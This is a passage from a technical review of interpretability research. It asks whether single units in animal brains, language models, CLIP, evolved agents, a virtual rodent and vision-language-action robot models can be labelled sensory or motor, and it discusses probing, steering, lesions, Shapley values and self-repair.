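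An absence of correlation doesn't rule out classes, because the neurons could form separate groups arranged symmetrically. Raposo and his colleagues therefore drew each neuron as an arrow whose two coordinates were its contributions to decoding choice and modality. If there were classes, many arrows would point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours. In all five rats, the angles between neighbouring arrows were no smaller than those between randomly drawn arrows.

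The researchers repeated the test with eight patterns of firing that a statistical method extracted from the recordings, in case the real classes depended on something other than choice and modality. This time one rat out of five had more close pairs than expected by chance. The test might miss faint clustering because the number of neurons per rat was modest (77 in one and 94 in another), but it clearly detected artificial clusters that they added to the data.

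The researchers could read out both choice and modality even though the neurons did not fall into classes. A weighted sum of the activity of each rat's neurons predicted its choice on 59 to 80 per cent of trials across rats, but could not predict the modality. A different weighted sum of the same neurons' activity predicted the modality on 57 to 84 per cent of trials, but not the choice. Each neuron contributed to both sums. The two sets of weights, treated as directions, were 86.5 degrees apart on average, close to a right angle.

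These neurons carry information about choices that the parietal cortex apparently doesn't control. Raposo's team temporarily silenced this area in four rats, two with a drug and two with a genetic method. The rats made more mistakes about flashes, but their judgments of clicks did not noticeably worsen. Yet the neurons' choice signals were about as strong on click trials as on flash trials. A researcher who had only the recordings could easily have concluded that these neurons play a motor role in decisions about sound.

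A much larger analysis partly supports the view that units do not fall into classes. Posani, Wang and colleagues, in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, used the International Brain Laboratory's mouse recordings to study more than 14,000 units in 43 regions of the cortex. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that they found no distinct groups of neurons within a region, except in the primary sensory areas. Groups did appear when they compared neurons from different regions, so pooling cells from several areas can create classes that no single area has. The final paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute. Co-author Stefano Fusi says there that neuroscientists spent decades discarding neurons whose responses they could not understand, which would make the remaining neurons look more orderly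 than the population.

In contrast, *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* applied a related test to neurons in the medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex during a task with two successive stimuli, and found significant clustering. In both areas, the responses, described by 16 numbers per neuron, were more clustered than a random cloud of points. This does not show that the neurons fall into clear-cut types, because a population could be more clustered than chance and still be mostly a continuum. But it does make it unsafe to conclude that the parietal cortex never has groups of similar cells, and whether it has them may depend on the task.

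Networks trained on laboratory tasks also develop mixed units. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* trained a recurrent network (one that feeds its activity back into itself) to judge either colour or motion, depending on a cue. About 21.6 per cent of its units responded to both the cue and the stimulus. The study also counts units that respond to both red and green, or to both directions of motion, as mixed. Those units combine two values of one variable, so they would not count as mixed by the standard used for the rats.

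### Evidence for superposition in language models

Superposition, unlike random mixing, requires more features than neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in language models by checking how many neurons it takes to identify a feature. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property of the text from the model's activity, each limited to at most $k$ neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature. If it takes several, and each also responds to many other things, superposition is more likely.

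"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 features, such as the language of a text, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models were small by later standards, and the work predates the widespread use of sparse autoencoders. In the early layers, many neurons responded to many unrelated word combinations. A sparse combination of such neurons represented the phrase "social security", for example, though none of them was specific to it. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to broad properties such as "this is Python code".

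A second line of evidence came from the weights. Small artificial models built to study superposition typically have large weights and negative offsets. The offsets serve the same purpose as the −1 in the formula for R above, without which R would respond whenever either neuron was active. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the MLP layers.

The neuron a probe identifies depends on the examples used to train it. A probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from other people's names may identify a neuron for anything political, while one trained to distinguish them from random words may identify a neuron for people in general. Even a neuron that passes every test might also respond to something absent from the data, so Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues say they can't conclusively establish that a neuron has a single meaning.

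Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, put a number on superposition. They train an SAE on a layer, calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity over many texts, and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of neurons. A value of $\psi$ above 1 indicates superposition. Four features with equal shares of the activity in a layer of two neurons give $F = 4$ and $\psi = 2$. If one feature has 70 per cent of the activity and the other three have 10 per cent each, $F$ falls to 2.56 and $\psi$ to 1.28.

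In artificial models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In Pythia-70M it peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined, which matches the earlier probing results. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement is fairly good evidence that superposition in small language models is heaviest in the early layers.

Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, but it is better read as an index of how evenly the model uses its features. Four independent features need four neurons to avoid all overlap, however unequal their activity. A feature that is active on one token in a million adds almost nothing to $F$, yet the model still has to store it. $F$ also counts only features that the SAE has found.

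Bereska and colleagues also point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things without superposition. For example, two neurons can represent two features along the diagonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random noise during training can also lead a network to encode a feature redundantly across several neurons. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition without a count of the features.

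### Neurons that summarise the preceding text

In a transformer, attention allows a neuron to combine sources from hundreds of positions. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied how this happens in the first layer of GPT-2 small. A head's attention to position $i$ is approximately

$$\frac{p_i\,c(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\,c(x_j)}$$

Here $p_i$ depends on how far back the position is, and $c(x_i)$ on which token is there. Replacing the true attention pattern with this approximation moves only about 5 per cent of the attention to different positions.

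The denominator is a complication, because it makes the influence of each token depend on all the others. Gibson noticed that it hardly matters for some heads. When a head spreads its attention widely and pays little regard to content, the denominator is an average over many tokens, so it stays close to the same value within a text. Gibson measured it on one sample text and treated it as a constant. The joint contribution of six such heads to a neuron is then a plain weighted sum:

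$$\sum_i p_i\,g(x_i)$$

The value of $g$ for each token in the vocabulary comes from the model's weights and that single sample text, so researchers can read a neuron's list of $g$ values without searching a large collection of texts. Gibson found hundreds of first-layer neurons that appear to track general properties of text, including some that the sample text did not have.

Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Tokens such as "British", "Australia", "favour" and "colour" push its input up, and "Texas", "mom", "favor" and "color" push it down. The fragment "recogn" also pushes it up, presumably because GPT-2 splits "recognise" after it. Each word is one of several hundred terms in the sum, so deleting one "colour" from a long article would barely change the neuron's activity.

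Labels based on individual tokens, such as the input score of Arad and colleagues, would miss such a neuron. Its activity may peak on "the" or "of" because its input comes from earlier tokens. The neuron also complicates the idea that early layers only deal with nearby tokens, since it responds to the style of a whole passage after a single round of attention.

The approximation has limits. Gibson fixed the current token as "the" and the position as halfway through the model's maximum text length. Some of the six heads give more weight to very common words, so their denominators change in texts with an unusual number of those words, such as computer code. The sum also leaves out the neuron's nonlinear function, which is applied afterwards, and the contributions of other first-layer heads, so a neuron that sums the context might still become active only when the current token is a particular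 one.

### Sound and light, pictures and words

In Raposo's rats, a neuron that fired more before one choice on sound trials usually did so on light trials too, with a correlation of 0.74 between the two preferences. For 218 of 272 neurons, a weighted sum of the responses to sound and to light predicted the response to both together better than the neuron's average did. This sum typically accounted for 68 per cent of the variation. Most of the mixing was therefore additive, though the remaining third could reflect some interaction as well as noise.

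The best-known artificial counterparts are in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the written word "spider". Such neurons combine pictures and written words as evidence for one idea, but both reach them as pixels because the neurons are in the half of CLIP that processes images.

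Pictures and words usually agree, so either could explain a neuron's activity. Researchers can separate the two sources by making them conflict, as physiologists do with antisaccades. When Goh and colleagues attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, so the written word can evidently outweigh the object in the model's output. However, the test changes the whole image, so attributing the error to particular neurons would require ablating them and checking whether CLIP then classifies the apple correctly.

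## Units in networks that control a body

A network that controls a robot, a simulated animal or a video game character affects its own next input, because moving the body changes the camera's view. CLIP's outputs, by contrast, have no effect on the next image it receives. "Sensory" and "motor" are close to their original meanings in a network that controls a body, since it has sensors at one end and muscles or motors at the other. The hidden units in between are harder to label, because the activity of a unit that drives a movement also correlates with whatever the movement brings into view.

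### When an action changes the next observation

Suppose a robot's camera measures the angle $x$ between a target and straight ahead. One hidden unit, $m$, makes the robot turn by random amounts so that it explores, and receives nothing from the camera. Each turn changes the next reading:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - m_t$$

If $x_t$ and $m_t$ are independent and both have standard deviation $s$, the correlation between the unit's activity and the next reading is

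$$\frac{-s^2}{s\cdot\sqrt{2}\,s} \approx -0.71$$

This correlation makes the unit look like a fairly good target detector. If each turn lasts one step, timing shows that it isn't one, because its activity comes before the change in the reading. But if each turn lasts two steps, the unit's activity on the second step has the same correlation of −0.71 with the reading at that moment. Language models also take the text they write as input, but researchers can avoid the problem by studying them on fixed text.

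One remedy is to record the camera's output in one run and feed it to the network again, ignoring the network's commands. The random unit would now produce new turns unrelated to the recording, so the correlation would fall to about zero, while a real target detector would still follow the target. If the network has no randomness, replaying its own observations from the same starting state reproduces the same activity, so the researcher has to change something else, such as the activity of one unit.

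Another remedy is to clamp the actions, so that the body carries out a preset series of movements whatever commands the network computes. The researcher can then steer a unit and see how the commands change while the observations stay the same. Clamping can also separate the command from the movement, much as an antisaccade separates the stimulus from the movement.

Researchers can also open the feedback loop completely by holding the observation constant. If a unit keeps up a walking rhythm while the camera image and joint readings are frozen, the network must be generating the rhythm internally.

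These methods can miss effects that depend on the body. A unit that turns a robot's head slightly to the left might improve its grasp only because the robot then sees the object from a better angle. A researcher who clamps the robot's actions would record a change in the head command but none in the grasp. Steering the same unit while the robot moves freely would show the effect on the grasp, but not how it came about.

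### An evolved agent with two interneurons

In a small enough agent, researchers can follow the whole loop from sensors to movement and back. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, studied a simulated circular agent that moves left and right along a line. Its eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees, each of which excites a sensory neuron more strongly the closer an object is. All seven sensory neurons connect to a small group of interneurons, which also connect to one another. The interneurons drive two motor neurons, and the difference between the two outputs sets the agent's acceleration.

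The state $s_i$ of each interneuron changes according to

$$\tau_i\,\frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{7} w_{ki}\,o_k$$

The first sum is the input from the interneurons, including the neuron itself, and the second is the input from the sensory neurons, whose outputs are $o_k$. The function $\sigma$ keeps each neuron's output between 0 and 1, $g_j$ and $\theta_j$ set the function's slope and threshold, and $\tau_i$ determines how quickly the neuron responds. An interneuron's activity therefore depends on what the agent saw earlier as well as on what it sees now.

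The agent had two tasks. In one, it had to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines. In the other, it had to balance a pole attached to its centre. It sensed the falling objects and the pole with the same seven rays, and it received no signal indicating which task it was doing.

Candadai and Izquierdo set the network's parameters by simulated evolution. They started with random values, kept the best 4 per cent of each generation and filled the next with mutated copies. To evolve an agent that could do both tasks, they multiplied its two scores, so failing at either task gave a low combined score. They ran the evolution 100 times in each condition. The smallest networks that could do either task had two interneurons, and two were also enough for both.

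| Best agent with two interneurons | Catching circles, avoiding lines | Balancing the pole |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved for catching and avoiding | 98.5% | Little better than random |
| Evolved for balancing | No better than random | 98.4% |
| Evolved for both | 95.8% | 95.4% |

Skill at one task barely transferred to the other, so the tasks need different behaviour. Yet one agent did both well with the same two interneurons and fixed connections.

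To find out how, Candadai and Izquierdo first opened the loop by holding the object still relative to the agent. For every fixed input, the network settled into a single resting state. Some of these states were shared between behaviours, and others occurred in only one.

They then let the agent move and compared its activity in the two tasks. During one phase of catching a circle and one phase of balancing the pole, the input to the interneurons, their activity and the output of the motor neurons were almost identical. But the agent saw the objects with different rays. It kept the circle near ray 1, while the pole swung around ray 3 and across rays 4, 5 and 6. Different rays can give the interneurons the same total input because each interneuron receives only a weighted sum.

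During this phase, someone recording only the interneurons could not have told whether the agent was tracking a circle or balancing a pole. A label such as "circle detector" would fit the interneurons in only one of the tasks, a general problem with labelling units that serve several purposes. The behaviours differed because of the agent's position relative to the object, which depended on earlier events in the trial.

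This detailed analysis covers only the best agent, whose network was so small that reuse was almost unavoidable. If each task needs two interneurons and the agent has only two, the tasks must share them. The experiment shows that a network can reuse neurons without a signal to switch between tasks, but a larger network might still use different neurons for each task.

### Lesions and the Shapley value

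The network's minimum size suggests that both interneurons matter in each task, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. Lesioning a unit, which in a simulation means ablating it, and measuring how far performance falls shows the unit's contribution only if no other unit can do the same job. Aharonov, Keinan, Ruppin and colleagues, who studied evolved controllers, therefore lesioned many combinations of units and divided the credit with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

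Let $v(S)$ be the agent's performance when only the units in the set $S$ are intact. If there are $n$ units in the full set $N$, the Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the improvement from restoring unit $i$ when the units in $S$ already work. The fraction is the share of all restoration orders in which exactly those units come before $i$. The formula averages a unit's contribution over every order, as the Shapley–Shubik method does for inputs. The values of all the units add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the intact agent and one with every unit lesioned.

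Suppose two units, A and B, can each steer a robot perfectly alone. Performance is 0 with neither unit and 1 with A, B or both. Lesioning either unit alone changes nothing because the other still works, so single lesions suggest that neither matters. But if a researcher starts with both lesioned and restores A first, A adds 1 and B adds 0. Restoring B first reverses these values. Each unit's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is 0.5.

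The Shapley value corrects the mistake but does not show how the units work together. The table compares the redundant pair with two other pairs. Its last column gives the interaction test for conjunctions, applied to performance: $v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$.

| Pair | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(A)$ | $v(B)$ | $v(AB)$ | Loss from lesioning A | Shapley value of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
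| Either unit is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Each unit does half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both units are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three pairs have the same Shapley values, so researchers also need the interaction to tell whether a pair is redundant. Partial information decomposition makes this distinction for information.

For Candadai and Izquierdo's agent, the complete calculation would need only four combinations of intact and lesioned interneurons in each task. But the number of combinations doubles with each added unit, reaching 1,024 for ten units and about $3\times10^{38}$ for 128. In larger networks, researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of orders.

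A Shapley value measures how important a unit is to the task, not whether its role is sensory or motor. A robot that can't see the target and a robot that can't turn towards it may score equally badly. A lesion also changes where the agent goes and what it sees, so the loss in performance includes the effects of those changed observations.

### A virtual rodent

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, studied a larger network that controls a simulated rat. They based the body on measurements of laboratory rats and gave it 38 controllable degrees of freedom. The network receives a 64-by-64-pixel image from a camera on the head, along with touch signals and information about the body's posture and movement.

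One network learned four tasks without a cue identifying the current task. The rat had to run along a corridor and jump over gaps, collect orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, or touch an orb twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. The network had a recurrent core, trained to predict future reward, and one to three recurrent policy layers, trained to choose movements. The policy layers received the core's output and also received the body's posture signals directly.

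To compare layers with behaviour, Merel and colleagues sorted moments into 50 clusters by what the body was doing. They calculated each layer's average activity in every cluster and then the similarity between each pair of clusters. A second table of similarities came from the measurements of behaviour themselves. If $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of clusters $i$ and $j$ in the layer's activity and $L_{ij}$ their similarity in behaviour, centred kernel alignment compares the two tables:

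$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that behaviours with similar movements also have proportionally similar activity.

The policy layers matched fast movements (5 to 25 hertz) better than the core did. The core's match with behaviour was moderate, and stronger for slow changes (0.3 to 5 hertz). The core's activity also differed more between tasks, while the policy layers partly reused the same patterns for behaviours that several tasks share, such as running. In networks with three policy layers, the last matched fast movements best and the first matched slow ones. Surprisingly, even the policy layers did not strongly represent the forces that the muscles had to produce, and matched posture and behaviour better.

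These comparisons are not enough to establish that the core is sensory and the policy layers are motor. Merel and colleagues recorded the sensory input, but the measurements they compared with the layers all describe posture, movement or force. Some of these, such as joint angles, are also part of the input. A policy layer could match the movement of a leg because it controls the movement or because it receives the leg's position through the direct connection. Merel and colleagues note a related effect in their data, where random variation in the movements returns through the senses to neurons that have no noise of their own.

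Lesions give better evidence. In the two-touch task, Merel and colleagues silenced neurons whose activity changed most during a particular behaviour by holding them at their average values. Silencing 64 of the 128 neurons in the last policy layer disrupted a spinning jump that the rat used to reach the orb. When they silenced core neurons, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. These results support a motor role for the policy layer and suggest that the core helps to direct movements towards objects.

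They also tried the reverse, overwriting a layer's activity with its average pattern during a spin. This could make the rat spin, depending on its posture at the time, and worked more reliably in layers closer to the output. Doing the same to the core rarely produced a spin but occasionally caused dashes like those the rat made when searching.

The division between core and policy layers is partly a result of the design, since only the policy layers learned to choose movements. The lesions also affected up to half a layer at once. Losing half of the last layer before the output would probably disrupt many movements, so the experiment provides little evidence about the role of any one neuron in that layer.

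### Neurons for speed and height in robot models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Developers usually start with a transformer that already handles images and text, then train it on recorded robot movements. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, outputs commands as special action tokens. The model π0.5 has about 3 billion parameters and adds a second network, the action expert, which takes the first network's activity as input and generates a short series of movements. Much of the research uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket.

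Vision-language-action models are built from language models, so the logit lens still works on them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) applied it to the output weights of MLP neurons and found many that favour words with a shared meaning, although the trained model outputs only robot actions. Action tokens made up at least a few per cent of the favoured tokens in every layer and were most common in the last, so these models do not switch sharply from words to movements at any one layer.

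Häon and colleagues tested whether the words are related to the movements by setting groups of 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA to fixed values. Over ten LIBERO tasks with ten runs each, the robot's hand moved 27.7 per cent further on average when they fixed neurons that favour words for "fast" than when they fixed neurons that favour words for "slow". The effect ranged from slightly negative to large, depending on the settings. Because the test compared the two groups with each other, it doesn't show whether the "fast" neurons sped the arm up or the "slow" ones slowed it down.

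A test on a real robot arm suggests that the "slow" neurons were responsible. Häon and colleagues used another model, π0-FAST, and compared steering the "slow" or "fast" neurons with steering random neurons and with no steering. They computed the commands for every condition at once but let the arm carry out only the unsteered ones. This clamped-action design kept the images the same in every condition. Steering the "slow" neurons produced commands for the smallest movements, while steering the "fast" or random neurons produced commands much like the unsteered model's.

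In a second test, the steered models controlled the arm themselves and had to lift a toy penguin into a basket. Over ten runs, steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, while steering the "high" neurons again made little difference. Together, the tests are good evidence that some groups of neurons have a specific motor role. The clamped test shows that steering immediately affects the commands, and the penguin test shows that such an effect can persist when the arm's movements change what the model sees.

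### Features for stages of a task and for objects

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features interpretable, because each was active at a consistent event or in a consistent scene. However, most features seemed to be specific to particular training recordings. At layer 5 of the version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, a classifier identified only 32 of 2,044 features as general. In a version trained on DROID, a more varied collection of robot recordings, it identified 104 of 2,046.

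The classifier learned from only 30 hand-labelled features, and Swann and colleagues left out ambiguous cases, so the exact shares are uncertain. A feature that is active throughout one recording is also particularly hard to label as sensory or motor. It might represent the kitchen in the picture or the robot's movements there, because the two always occur together in that recording.

General features are more useful because they appear in many scenes. Feature 128, one of these, is active when the robot's hand is above an object it is about to pick up. When Swann and colleagues steered with it in three LIBERO tasks, the arm approached the object and hovered over it without grasping. Feature 1902 is normally active while the robot carries an object and becomes stronger near the destination. Steering with it, also in three tasks, made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.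 In one task, the arm pushed the basket out of the way. In their main results, the researchers describe these movements but do not give success rates.

The movements fit the features' normal activity, so this is better evidence than correlation alone. But feature 1902 could still be either sensory or motor. It might command the arm to carry something to the destination, or it might represent the object as already in the robot's hand. A robot with a false signal that it was holding the soup would also skip the grasp and go to the basket. Researchers could distinguish the two by steering the feature on recorded images and checking whether this changes only the commands or also later units that represent the contents of the hand.

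Swann and colleagues also found that many features with clear activity patterns had weak or unpredictable effects when steered, so features 128 and 1902 shouldn't be taken as typical.

Steering can also affect which object the robot chooses. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that Swann and colleagues used SAE features to change π0.5's choice of object on a real robot when the model had no instruction. It also summarises *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, in which Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues changed the grasp and the chosen object by shifting the model's activity slightly along particular directions. Changing the robot's choice is a stronger test than finding a unit that detects mugs, because it links the representation of an object to an action. It doesn't show whether the intervention changed the model's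 representation of the objects or its selection among them.

### Features that predict failure

A feature may predict whether a robot will succeed without influencing the result. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten LIBERO tasks, and it succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time. They trained an SAE on the model's activity at layer 0, averaged over the parts of the image. For each feature, they selected the 30 runs in which its average activity over 40 steps peaked highest.

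Only one of these 30 runs succeeded for feature 480, compared with 28 for feature 1578. Feature 480 tended to become more active when the arm reached a moka pot and stayed nearly still beside it. In one task, feature 1578 was active while the arm carried an object towards a basket.

These are correlations, and the closed loop offers a simple explanation. When the arm gets stuck, the camera keeps showing an arm beside a pot. A feature that detects this view will stay active and predict failure, even if it has no effect on the arm. The features' position in the first layer, layer 0, supports this explanation, as does the fact that the average covers only image tokens.

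Differences between tasks may also contribute. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12 per cent of its attempts to put both moka pots on the stove, so 30 runs of that task would include only three or four successes on average, regardless of feature activity. The runs with the highest activity of feature 480 came from four tasks, so the low success rate on that one task cannot be the whole explanation. Failed runs also continued for the full 520 steps, which gave a feature more time to reach a high peak than in a shorter, successful run.

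To test prediction more carefully, Rogers and colleagues restarted the simulation from saved moments and checked whether the robot could still succeed, which let them estimate when each failure became unavoidable. Before that point, a classifier using the SAE features distinguished future failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.5 for guessing, so the features give some early warning of failure.

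*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes steering as the test of whether a robot model uses a feature. The study did not include steering, so its results give no evidence of a motor role. If raising feature 480 made the arm stall in tasks it normally completes, the feature would have a motor role as well as detecting stalled arms.

### Replaying a whole layer

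Grant and colleagues intervened on entire layers instead of single features. They recorded a model's activity during one task and copied it into the same model while it faced a different scene and instruction. In π0.5, they overwrote the last two layers of the action expert at every step. Leaving out near-ties, the resulting commands were closer to those of the recorded task 99.6 per cent of the time, and the robot completed its current task in 2.6 per cent of cases. In SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, two models with different designs, the commands were closer to those of the recorded task 52.1 and 57.0 per cent of the time, respectively.

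They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm, which had to put a soft toy in a bowl or stack blocks. With the recorded activity, the arm did the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size caused this in 1 of 48 runs. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to where the object had been in all 50 runs.

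Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores movements as paths to fixed positions rather than as actions on objects. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because overwriting the last two layers with recorded activity at every step prevents nearly all new visual information from reaching the commands. The arm should then follow the old path even if the model normally tracks objects. Without the recorded activity, the arm did go to the object's new position. They also cite tests that support their view better, in which moving objects slightly caused π0.5 to fail most of its attempts.

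The experiment does establish that the late layers of the action expert are enough to determine the movement. Grant and colleagues replaced activity in each part of SmolVLA separately. The recorded task prevailed in 78.6 per cent of comparisons when they replaced the action expert's activity, and in 25.6 per cent when they replaced activity in the part that reads images and text. The first replacement made the arm reach for the wrong place, while the second usually made it stall. These effects resemble those of lesions in the virtual rodent's policy layers and core.

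The researchers' tests of language reveal information that the model represents but may not need. The researchers gave each model an empty instruction and measured how often it still completed the task.

| Model | Set of LIBERO tasks | Success with the instruction | Success with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5 | Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 100% | 96.0% |
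| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 98.0% | 12.0% |

In every model that takes instructions, a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the late layers with over 99 per cent accuracy. OpenVLA-OFT performed almost as well without the instruction in the object tasks, where the scene usually makes the goal clear. In the goal tasks, where the same scene allows several goals, success collapsed without the instruction. A unit that represents the instruction could therefore affect the robot strongly in the goal tasks but hardly at all in the object tasks.

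Grant and colleagues also ablated single SAE features. Depending on the model, this had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the concept-task combinations tested, perhaps because several features carried the same information, like the redundant pair of units. But in most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40 per cent of ablations lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. They also report that *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) found lower success in OpenVLA and π0.5 after suppressing features active at particular events in a task.

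If a robot succeeds less often after a feature is ablated, the experiment needs a careful control, because passing activity through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can itself make the robot fail. When Grant and colleagues averaged the SAE's features over π0.5's 50 action tokens, success dropped from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, although the SAE still captured over 95 per cent of the variation in activity. Even with a good control, failure alone isn't enough to identify a feature's role, since the robot may have been unable to see the object or to close its hand. Running the ablated model on recorded images would at least show which commands change, without the robot's mistakes also changing what it sees.

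## When a single unit has no stable role

Better experiments would reveal the roles of some units. For others the question may have no answer, because the labels "sensory" and "motor" assume that each unit has a role for researchers to find. The case for labelling single units rests on four premises:

1. What drives a unit and what the unit drives together fix its role.
2. These facts belong to the unit itself, not to the way someone describes the network.
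3. They hold across inputs and tasks.
4. Sensory and motor are distinct kinds.

A motor neuron in the spinal cord satisfies all four conditions fairly well, because a membrane separates it from other cells and its fibre runs to the same muscle whatever the animal is doing. Hidden units in artificial networks have neither advantage.

### Later layers can compensate for a missing part

Researchers usually ablate a unit to find out what it drives. The result is easy to interpret only if the rest of the network behaves as it did before, and in language models it often doesn't.

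In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt and later layers respond to the change. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the replacement also deprives later layers of the original output.

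In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after an earlier one was removed. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. The developers trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

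$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

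Some of this repair happens without any backup component. The model divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything else in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

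If the original logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation alone makes up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

Both studies ablated heads or whole layers, which are much larger than a neuron or an SAE feature. But normalisation must affect anything that writes to the residual stream, if only slightly for a small unit. Anyone who assigns a motor label based on ablation therefore has to specify whether it refers to the direct or total effect. In the example above, the same head correctly scores 0.5 by one measure and 0.2 by the other.

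### A dormant direction can produce the expected effect

Interventions can also make a direction look more important than it is, as when researchers patch along the sum of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

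Unit $h_3$ carries the signal, $h_1$ is disconnected and $h_2$ is dormant. The table shows the results of running the network on $x = 1$ and patching in activity from a run on $x = 5$.

| Direction patched | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches make the output 5, although the network never uses $h_2$ in normal operation.

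For a real model, they used GPT-2 small and unfinished sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go somewhere together and one of them hands something to the other. If John is the giver, the model should supply "Mary" as the next word. They trained one direction in an MLP layer to carry the order of the two names. Its effect on the logit difference was 46.7 per cent, compared with −8 per cent for the whole MLP. When they removed the part of the direction that the next weight matrix ignores, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. The same removal reduced the effect of a direction trained in the residual stream much less, from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

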